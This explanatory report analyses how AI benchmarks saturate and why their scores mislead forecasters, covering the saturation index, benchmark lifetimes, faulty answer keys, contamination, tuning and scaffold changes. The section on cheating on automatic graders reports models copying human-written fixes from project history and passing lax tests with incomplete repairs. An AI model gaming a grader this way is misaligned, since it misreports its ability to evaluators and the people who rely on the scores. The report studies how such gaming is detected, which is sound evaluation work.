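The forecasts for 2026 are the strongest reason for doubt. Cotra had been among the best forecasters for 2025, and the spring panel was forecasting only eight months ahead, yet actual results soon passed or nearly passed both of their time-horizon forecasts. Forecasters do seem to have become better at predicting next year's score on an established benchmark while progress keeps its recent pace, but there is little sign that they can predict a change in that pace.

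Their longer-range forecasts remain largely untested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters on the institute's panel expect AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast is lower. The next questions from the 2022 tournament also resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

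## How benchmarks reach their ceiling and how long they last

Forecasters are most accurate when predicting next year's score on an established benchmark, but established benchmarks often have few useful years left. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores from 92.6% to 96.0% for six leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The best model missed about 8 questions and the weakest about 15, so the ranking depended on a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

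A benchmark's easiest questions are the first to stop being useful for comparing leading models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) represents a benchmark as a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty, with models answering harder ones as their ability improves. Once every leading model answers a question correctly, that question no longer helps to compare them. It still counts towards the score, so scores keep rising while fewer questions distinguish the leading models.

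### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because a test can still separate models that all do better than people.

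Forecasters need the distinction because scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again. In their conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which scores stayed close together until new kinds of model raised them.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects, may now have stagnated. In OpenAI's table, three Anthropic models score 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%, a spread that chance could easily produce. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The three models' scores therefore look stagnated below the exam's ceiling, unless wrong answer keys put the real ceiling much lower than 90%.

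### The saturation index

To compare many benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of tasks n:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), where m = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. R is the actual gap divided by SE. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S reaches 0.7 and "very high" when it reaches 0.9.

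In the textbook formula, m would be n, the actual number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest ones would otherwise have almost no standard error and hardly ever count as saturated. This choice greatly changes the result, as the table below shows for a benchmark with 1,000 tasks, a top score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 90%.

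| Value of m | Standard error | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 37 points | 0.13 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 32 (square root of n) | 6.6 points | 0.76 | 0.56 | Moderate |
| 1,000 (full sample) | 1.2 points | 4.3 | Almost 0 | Very low |

The same five-point gap can therefore put a benchmark in the top, middle or bottom category. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on their own data. When they switched from the square root to the full sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they ignored test size, 23.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88, so the index shows fairly well which of two benchmarks is more saturated but is a poor basis for counting how many are saturated.

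The count is probably too high by ordinary statistical standards. An index of 0.7 corresponds to an R of about 0.6. On a test with 1,000 tasks, the same gap is 3.4 standard errors if m is the full number of tasks, and most statisticians would accept that as a real difference. There is some reason to use the larger standard error, since differences in prompts and scaffolds also add noise that more tasks do not remove. But nobody has shown that setting m to the square root of the number of tasks accounts for this noise correctly.

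The index also measures only the first of the two conditions. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always near it. If the top five models scored between 10% and 12% on 1,000 tasks, the index would be 0.94, even though each model would fail at least 88% of them.

The method makes little difference to the conclusion for GPQA Diamond. The five best scores in OpenAI's table range from 96.0% down to 93.7%, which gives an index of 0.93. The index falls to 0.34 with the full sample, but the 2.3-point gap is then only one standard error, which chance could easily produce, and the scores leave almost no room for improvement.

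### What 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They collected candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

Older benchmarks were only modestly more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference is not statistically significant. It may understate the effect of age, because developers tend to drop tests that no longer distinguish between their models. The old benchmarks that still appear in their reports are therefore likely to be among the more durable ones.

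The larger benchmarks were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend bigger test sets partly for this reason. But some of that result follows from the formula, because adding tasks lowers the standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores don't change. More tasks make small differences easier to detect, but they don't give a model at 98% more room to improve.

Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. Even if secrecy cut the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests also showed no meaningful difference, and this comparison is more informative because the groups had 28 and 31 benchmarks of similar age. Tests in several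 languages looked more durable at first, but they were 16 months younger on average, so they had had less time to become saturated.

Benchmarks made by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but it soon became saturated. In OpenAI's table, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best score on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, is 95.0%.

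### Deriving a benchmark's life

A snapshot of 60 benchmarks doesn't show how long any of them lasted. The logistic curve gives a way to estimate this. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds of a score also grow steadily, and a benchmark's life is the distance it has to cover divided by the yearly gain:

life in years = (log-odds of the final score − log-odds of the starting score) / gain in log-odds per year

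If the best model starts at 10% on a test and the test counts as finished at 95%, the score has to rise by 5.14 log-odds, from −2.20 to 2.94. At 1.5 log-odds a year, the test lasts 3.4 years. The table shows how this lifespan depends on the starting score and the pace.

| Starting score | Distance to 95% in log-odds | Life at 1.5 a year | Life at 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
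| 1% | 7.5 | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 40% | 3.3 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. It also reports a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero.

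A benchmark that is very hard at first takes longer to reach its ceiling, but most of the extra time is of little use to a forecaster. At 1.5 log-odds a year, a score takes about three years to climb from 0.1% to 10%. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 0.1% equals 0.2 correct answers, so for much of that time models would get zero or one question right, with no visible trend. The stretch from 10% to 95%, where progress is easy to see, still lasts 3.4 years.

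To make a benchmark last longer, designers have to mix easier and harder tasks. A wide range of difficulty flattens the logistic curve, so the same yearly progress raises the score by less.

The formula also shows that faster progress shortens a benchmark's useful life. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that scores of 50% and 95% on FrontierMath's hardest tier are 14.4 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models would take 2.4 years to close that gap at 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, but about one year at 14 points a year, the pace since the first reasoning models.

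Even the one-year estimate was too long. Claude Fable 5 is about one point above the 50% level on the index, so it should score about 55% on the hardest tier. OpenAI's table lists it at 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. The comparison isn't exact because Epoch AI had revised the problems in June 2026, but models also seem to have improved faster in mathematics than on the tests that make up the index. An estimate based on average progress will be too long for any subject that developers push especially hard.

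### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Many people in the field believe benchmarks wear out faster than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* says that early image-recognition tests such as ImageNet drove progress for years, whereas the cycle now takes months. Epoch AI gives a more moderate estimate, saying that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Lists of saturated benchmarks are weak evidence that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking, because they would show shorter lifetimes for newer benchmarks even if nothing had changed. Suppose that benchmarks published in any year last a whole number of years from one to six, all equally common, so that their average life is 3.5 years. A list of saturated benchmarks made at the end of 2026 would include all those published at the start of 2020. It would include only the benchmarks from the start of 2024 that lasted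 three years or less, with an average life of 2 years, because the longer-lived ones would still be in use.

Comparing the pace of progress is fairer, and it also works for benchmarks that are still in use. In the next table, the starting score is the best one when the benchmark appeared or when a forecasting contest took it up, and the ending score is a leading one from about one or two years later. The last column gives the time scores would take to rise from 10% to 95% at the same pace, so that a benchmark doesn't look short-lived merely because its starting score was high.

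| Benchmark | Start | End | Gain in log-odds per year | Years from 10% to 95% at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% (August 2021) | 69.6% (June 2023) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| MMLU | 44% (August 2021) | 86.4% (June 2023) | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 92% (December 2025) | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (late 2024) | 80.9% (end of 2025) | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Cybench | 35% (late 2024) | 82% (end of 2025) | 2.1 | 2.4 |
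| OSWorld | 24.5% (late 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (late 2024) | 40.7% (end of 2025) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | 65.0% (September 2026) | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The scores for MATH, MMLU and the four benchmarks from late 2024 come from the forecasting contests and the 2025 survey. Gülen (2025) reports the 92% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored on GPQA Diamond. The first score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Live Science, and the last comes from OpenAI's table.

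Scores rose faster overall on the recent benchmarks. The median rate is 2.1 log-odds a year for the five that start in late 2024 or later, compared with 1.4 for the three earlier ones. At those rates, going from 10% to 95% would take about 2.5 years instead of 3.7. But the rates in the two groups overlap. Scores on MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, which both had a reputation for extreme difficulty, started at 7% and 8% three and a half years apart and rose at the same pace.

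Several of these figures are also sensitive to the start date or to how guessing is treated. If the FrontierMath row started a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%, the gain would fall from 3.5 to about 0.7 a year and the projected life would rise from 1.5 years to about seven. A model that guesses scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and subtracting the effect of guessing raises their gains to about 1.4 and 1.7 a year, which narrows the difference between old and new tests.

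Scores on Humanity's Last Exam can also rise a little without any progress. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) explains that the exam's makers tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly. The models could have answered some of the remaining questions but happened to get them wrong. A new model of the same ability would get some of those right. The makers foresaw how fast scores would rise, and wrote at the launch that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, for models with tools.

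The evidence supports a moderately faster pace since 2024, mostly on tasks in which a model works as an agent. It does not support a general fall in benchmark lifetimes from years to months. The formula predicts a life of a few months for a test on which scores start at 80%, and a designer can avoid starting that high. Epoch AI finds clearer signs of acceleration in measures that combine many tasks, but notes that few benchmarks span enough generations of models to check this.

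### Famous tests and forgotten ones

All eight benchmarks in the table are famous, so they aren't a random sample. Scores on famous tests may rise faster because developers target those tests. Journalists and researchers also write more about tests that saturated surprisingly quickly. But a test that saturates within weeks may never become famous.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) avoided some of this bias by collecting 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision, nearly all from before the current generation of models. Many went unused, and only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets that first had results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Many benchmarks therefore fell out of use because researchers lost interest,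 long before any model reached a ceiling.

Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, covering 654 benchmarks with enough data. In 43% of the curves the record rose more or less continuously, and in 35% it rose early and then levelled off. The other 22% stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stop rising because the technology is stuck, because few people are trying or because the test allows no higher score, and the shape of the curve alone doesn't show which.

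Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of puzzle benchmarks, jumped in 2026 by more than any formula with a steady yearly gain would have predicted. Models have to explore small games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2%, but GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9%.

However, whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% comes from a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. Forecasters can therefore still use the benchmark to track progress with the standard scaffold, but not with the other one. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, now reports both scores.

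Its staff had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. But with the second scaffold, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Designers who want a long-lasting test have to guess which human advantages will last, and the staff guessed wrong despite being well informed.

Many benchmarks still leave room for higher scores. OpenAI's table includes scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of this room exists because makers often replace a benchmark's tasks to keep it useful, as version numbers like 4.0 suggest. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but on an internal version with flaws from June to August 2026, it scored 39.0% and its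 predecessor scored 5.5%. A new version makes it possible to measure progress again, but it interrupts the trend line because scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

Changing the scoring rule can also make a saturated test distinguish between models again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed repeatedly on closely related prompts. Some of the extra spread is arithmetic. A model that succeeds 97% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row if the tries are independent, so the stricter rule mainly magnifies existing differences, though it does show a weakness that is easy to overlook in a score of 97%.

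### When no test shows what a model can't do

If a model fails nearly every task in a well-run test, it probably lacks the ability those tasks require, so the score sets an upper bound on what the model can do. A high score sets only a lower bound. A model that solves all of 100 tasks probably has a true success rate above 97% on similar tasks, but it would get the same score whether it was just good enough for the test or far beyond it.

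AI developers have used upper bounds on capability to justify releasing their models. A company that can show that a model fails at an essential step of a dangerous activity doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is. In early 2026, Anthropic could no longer make one such argument because Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests the company had used to rule out a certain level of research ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check a staff survey the way they can check a benchmark.

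Harder tests would restore the upper bound, but they are slow and expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. By the time the results are in, newer models may have mastered the tasks. METR has had this problem with its own tasks. In November 2026, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research were becoming harder to measure.

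Forecasters predicting when AI will be able to do a certain job can usually start from the fact that it can't do it yet. Without a test that the best models fail, forecasters have no upper bound on what AI can do and may not know whether it can already do the job. Their forecast then has to include some chance that the date has already passed.

### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

Two models that solve the same task get the same score, even if one goes straight to the answer and the other tries several wrong approaches first. The transcript, which is the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, preserves this difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether transcripts can show how capable a model is after its scores no longer do.

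The researchers simulated saturation with past models, in five steps:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. The models of one half-year served as references, and the aim was to estimate the ability of the next half-year's models.
2. They counted a task as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it.
3. They measured each model's true ability on the remaining, harder tasks, and kept those results hidden from the methods under test.
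4. They gave each method only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated tasks, so that the score itself could give nothing away.
5. They compared the estimates with the true abilities.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which shows more ability. Comparisons with reference models, whose abilities are known, place the new model on the ability scale. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. In the units of the scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Other methods, such as scoring one transcript at a time or measuring its length and style, did not do significantly better than the baseline across all subjects.

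But the baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if progress had stopped. A forecaster would at least extend the trend, and the comparison doesn't show how much transcripts would add to that forecast.

Pairwise judging worked best in programming and cybersecurity, the only subjects in which its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the exercise for earlier periods in mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. It did worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the sample. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three non-reasoning models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from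 the judges roughly halved the error, though with so few models this could be chance.

The method therefore failed when a new kind of model appeared, which is also when forecasters made some of their largest mistakes. An estimate that can be three units too low can't replace an upper bound, because an upper bound matters most for models that work in a new way.

The companies with the strongest models usually keep the models' reasoning private, and removing the reasoning from the transcripts made the errors three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science. In programming, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden. Every estimate also depends on reference models whose abilities have been measured on harder tasks. If no harder tasks exist, each generation's estimated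 abilities would have to serve as the reference for the next, and the errors could build up.

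## What makes a score unreliable before the ceiling

A benchmark can mislead forecasters long before its scores get near the ceiling. Answer keys contain mistakes, models train on the questions, and evaluators change their set-up between evaluations. The size of such an error often matters less to a forecaster than whether it changes over time. The table shows how three kinds of error would affect measured scores on an imaginary test where true scores rise by 10 points a year.

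| Year | True score | 10% of answer keys wrong | Every score 5 points too high | Inflation that grows by 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 54% | 65% | 70% |
| Gain per year | 10 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

Inflating every score by the same amount raises the trend line without changing its slope. If the inflation grows over time, progress looks 50% faster than it is. Errors in the answer key lower the trend line and slightly flatten its slope.

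### Wrong answer keys

The flattening gets much worse at high scores. Suppose again that 10% of the keys are wrong and that models always lose the point when the key is wrong. True scores of 90% and 98% then appear as 81% and 88%. The gain shrinks only from 8 to 7 points, but from 1.7 to 0.6 in log-odds. The test also appears to have 12 points left to gain, although the better model is within 2 points of the real ceiling of 90%. Dividing each score by 0.9 recovers the true values, but only if the error rate has been measured.

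In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, contain errors. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. They judged whether the question was clear, whether exactly one option was right and whether the answer key named that option, and they looked up the original source where they could. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors, including one with the suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

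Gema and colleagues warn that such errors change rankings, but their virology results show a much clearer effect on scores. Ten models scored 55% to 60% on all the virology questions and 86% to 93% on the 43 sound ones. When they dropped the faulty questions, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to a tie for first. The change in rank is weaker evidence, because the new ranking covers only those ten models, and they differ by at most three answers on the sound questions.

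*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removed questions leading models could answer, which probably raised the benchmark's share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it also leaves all 50 faulty ones, because the models' correct answers don't match the wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

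FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, had one of its agents and outside experts compare 321 chemistry and biology answers from Humanity's Last Exam with the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the answers contradicted published research, 50% agreed with it and 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

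Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. They found 668 sound, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections concern only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. Seven leading models gained 8 to 12 points on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of these gains implies that such questions make up about 26% of the exam's text-only part. Before the corrections, the models got between 8% and 20% of them right, so a perfect model would probably have scored a little under 80% on the original exam. The ceiling could be lower still if many of the uncertain questions are faulty. The best score in OpenAI's September table, 65.0%, is therefore much closer to the ceiling than the experts' 90% suggested. (The corrections may lean towards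 the models' own answers, because Zhai and colleagues used models to flag and repair questions.)

Errors in the answer key affect every model, so they mostly lower the whole trend and flatten its end. If someone corrects the key partway through, a forecaster who plotted original and corrected scores on the same line would count about ten points of correction as progress and overestimate the slope.

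### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. Benchmarks made from public exams or public code are especially likely to be contaminated, because developers train models on huge collections of text and code from the internet.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions of the same kind can reveal contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this with the AIME, a qualifying contest for the American mathematics olympiad. The 2024 problems had long been online, and the 2025 problems were new. To adjust for differences in difficulty between the years, the paper found the student rank that matched each model's 2025 score, then used the 2024 score at that rank as the model's predicted 2024 score. Many models beat the prediction, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about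 40%. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student tournament.

The comparison may understate the problem, because Balunovic and colleagues found questions online that closely resemble eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, although these were mostly easy ones.

Contamination distorts the apparent rate of improvement as well as the scores themselves. A model released before February 2024 cannot have trained on that year's AIME problems, but later models could have. A trend line through AIME 2024 scores is therefore too steep, because only the later scores are inflated. The real progress was still large. On the 2025 HMMT problems, models from before September 2024 scored under 10%, and reasoning models released before the contest did far better.

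### The dispute over SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has faulty tasks as well as contamination. Its 500 tasks come from real bugs in 12 public Python projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI, which published this version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, a new function had to be named "get_annotation", and a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to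 add.

These flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so the ceiling would be about 84% if no model could pass them. Scores seemed to fit that ceiling at first, as the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's own report. The model failed only about 30 tasks, so it passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. Either many of these were merely difficult, or its training data included details that the task descriptions left out.

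OpenAI had already found signs of such knowledge. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

Anthropic tried to check whether Mythos had memorised the official repairs. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the method. A Claude model compared each of Mythos's repairs with the official one and estimated the probability that Mythos had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos kept its lead over earlier models after Anthropic removed the suspicious repairs, however strict the threshold. This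 is good evidence that wholesale copying doesn't explain the jump, but weaker evidence about smaller memories. Remembering one function name may be enough to pass an unfair test, and a comparison of whole repairs could easily miss that. For MMMU-Pro, a test with images, Anthropic could not resolve its doubts about contamination and published no score, according to *Section 6* of the summary.

The jump from 80.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 93.9% is hard to interpret without a known ceiling. It is a gain of 1.3 log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.7 if the ceiling is 95%. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of the release, a forecaster says they converted SWE-bench scores into task lengths but never published the results, because they "could really be anything" without a known ceiling.

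Opinions differ on whether to keep using the benchmark. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results. The SWE-bench team considers it saturated at 93.9%, but still useful to developers whose models score lower. That seems reasonable for a model at 50%, since most of the tasks it fails are probably fair, but the benchmark doesn't help a forecaster who needs the trend of the best models.

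OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it because about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had flagged 27.4% of them and human engineers 34.1%. The post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Yet the best score was already 80.3%, which would be impossible if models failed every broken task. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

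### Cheating on automatic graders

Lax tests are one of several ways a model can get points without doing the task. In coding benchmarks, another is to copy the human-written fix, which the model may find if its files include the project's later history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from this history. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later history and cuts off network access.

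Evaluators can detect cheating by reading transcripts, or by closing the loophole and running the test again. The difference between the two scores then shows how much cheating raised the first one. For lax tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's audit gives only a rough upper limit on how much scores were inflated. Human reviewers considered the tests too lax on 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review found the same problem on 4.1%. Incomplete repairs could therefore have added at most 9.4 percentage points by the human count, or 4.1 by the AI-assisted one.

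Cheating probably makes trends too steep, because searching a project's files for the answer takes some skill, and newer models have more of it. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a rate of 3.9 log-odds a year, which is faster than on any of the eight benchmarks compared in the previous section. Some of the rise was surely real progress, but nobody has separated it from the effects of copying and contamination.

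### Tuning to the test

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions, by choosing the training methods and model versions that do best on the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that this happens gradually to every popular benchmark. Researchers keep the techniques that improve the score, and over time these techniques fit the test better than the ability it is meant to measure.

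Publishing only the best of several results inflates a score, even if nothing else is wrong with the test. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all equally good, and publishes the best result. On a 500-task benchmark with a true score of 80%, chance alone typically moves each result by about 1.8 points, and the best of ten independent results averages 2.8 points too high. On a 30-problem contest, the same selection adds about 11 points. In practice the gain is smaller, because versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

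Developers rarely publish how many versions they tried, so it is unclear how much tuning has added to the scores of leading models. The best check is a new test of the same kind that nobody has had time to tune for. Balunovic and colleagues run each model once per contest, with the settings its developer recommends, partly to avoid tuning of their own. A steady amount of tuning would raise a trend line without changing its slope, but developers usually put more effort into a benchmark as it becomes famous, which would also make the slope steeper.

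### Changes of scaffold, attempts and budget

Changes in the test set-up can look like progress even if the model stays the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits the time for each command-line task. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the usual limits and 92.1% under looser ones. Scores on recent benchmarks have risen by about 2 log-odds a year, so this difference of 0.9 log-odds equals more than five months of typical progress.

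Extra attempts can matter even more. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best in a knockout tournament that the model judged itself. GPT-5 got 38% of the points this way. One human grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and informally estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection. Comparing GPT-5's 38% with another model's single-attempt score would therefore badly mislead a forecaster.

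Other differences are harmless. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not work on their computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason. Leaving out 16 tasks could in theory change a score by up to 3.2 points, but it changed GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1.

To detect set-up effects, evaluators run the same model under both set-ups. Epoch AI had to do this in February 2026, when it improved its scaffold and raised its limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly, so it retested important models and removed the old results from its main graph. If it had kept the old results and only added new models tested under the new set-up, the graph would have shown a jump caused by the change in set-up rather than by better models.

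Using the same test set-up for every model affects only the level of the scores, not the slope. If developers spend more on testing each new model than they did on the last, the slope overstates how fast the models themselves are improving. This is the easiest distortion to prevent if the old models are still available.

### Sampling noise

Even a perfect test gives slightly different results each time, because it has a limited number of tasks and models answer with some randomness. The standard error of a score p is √( p(1 − p)/n ), where n is the number of independent answers. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value.

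A score's margin of error depends on how many answers are independent, which can be hard to decide. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests with 130 problems in total. It answered each problem four times, and Balunovic and colleagues treat the 520 answers as independent, which gives a margin of 2.4 points either way. But a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again. For predicting how GPT-5 would do on new problems of this kind, the effective sample size is closer to 130, and the margin is almost 5 points.

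Noise makes the slope uncertain, especially over short periods. It doesn't systematically distort the level or the slope, because it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If one model scores 80% on a 200-task test and its successor scores 84%, the 4-point gain has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so there may have been no progress. Comparing the two models task by task narrows the margin. Graphs that show only record scores are biased upward, however, because a record is more likely to be a lucky result than an unlucky one.

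Many benchmark makers ignore noise. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A score free of these errors can still mislead if the test measures something other than what people think it measures. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. They consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of the ability to solve such problems. They are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

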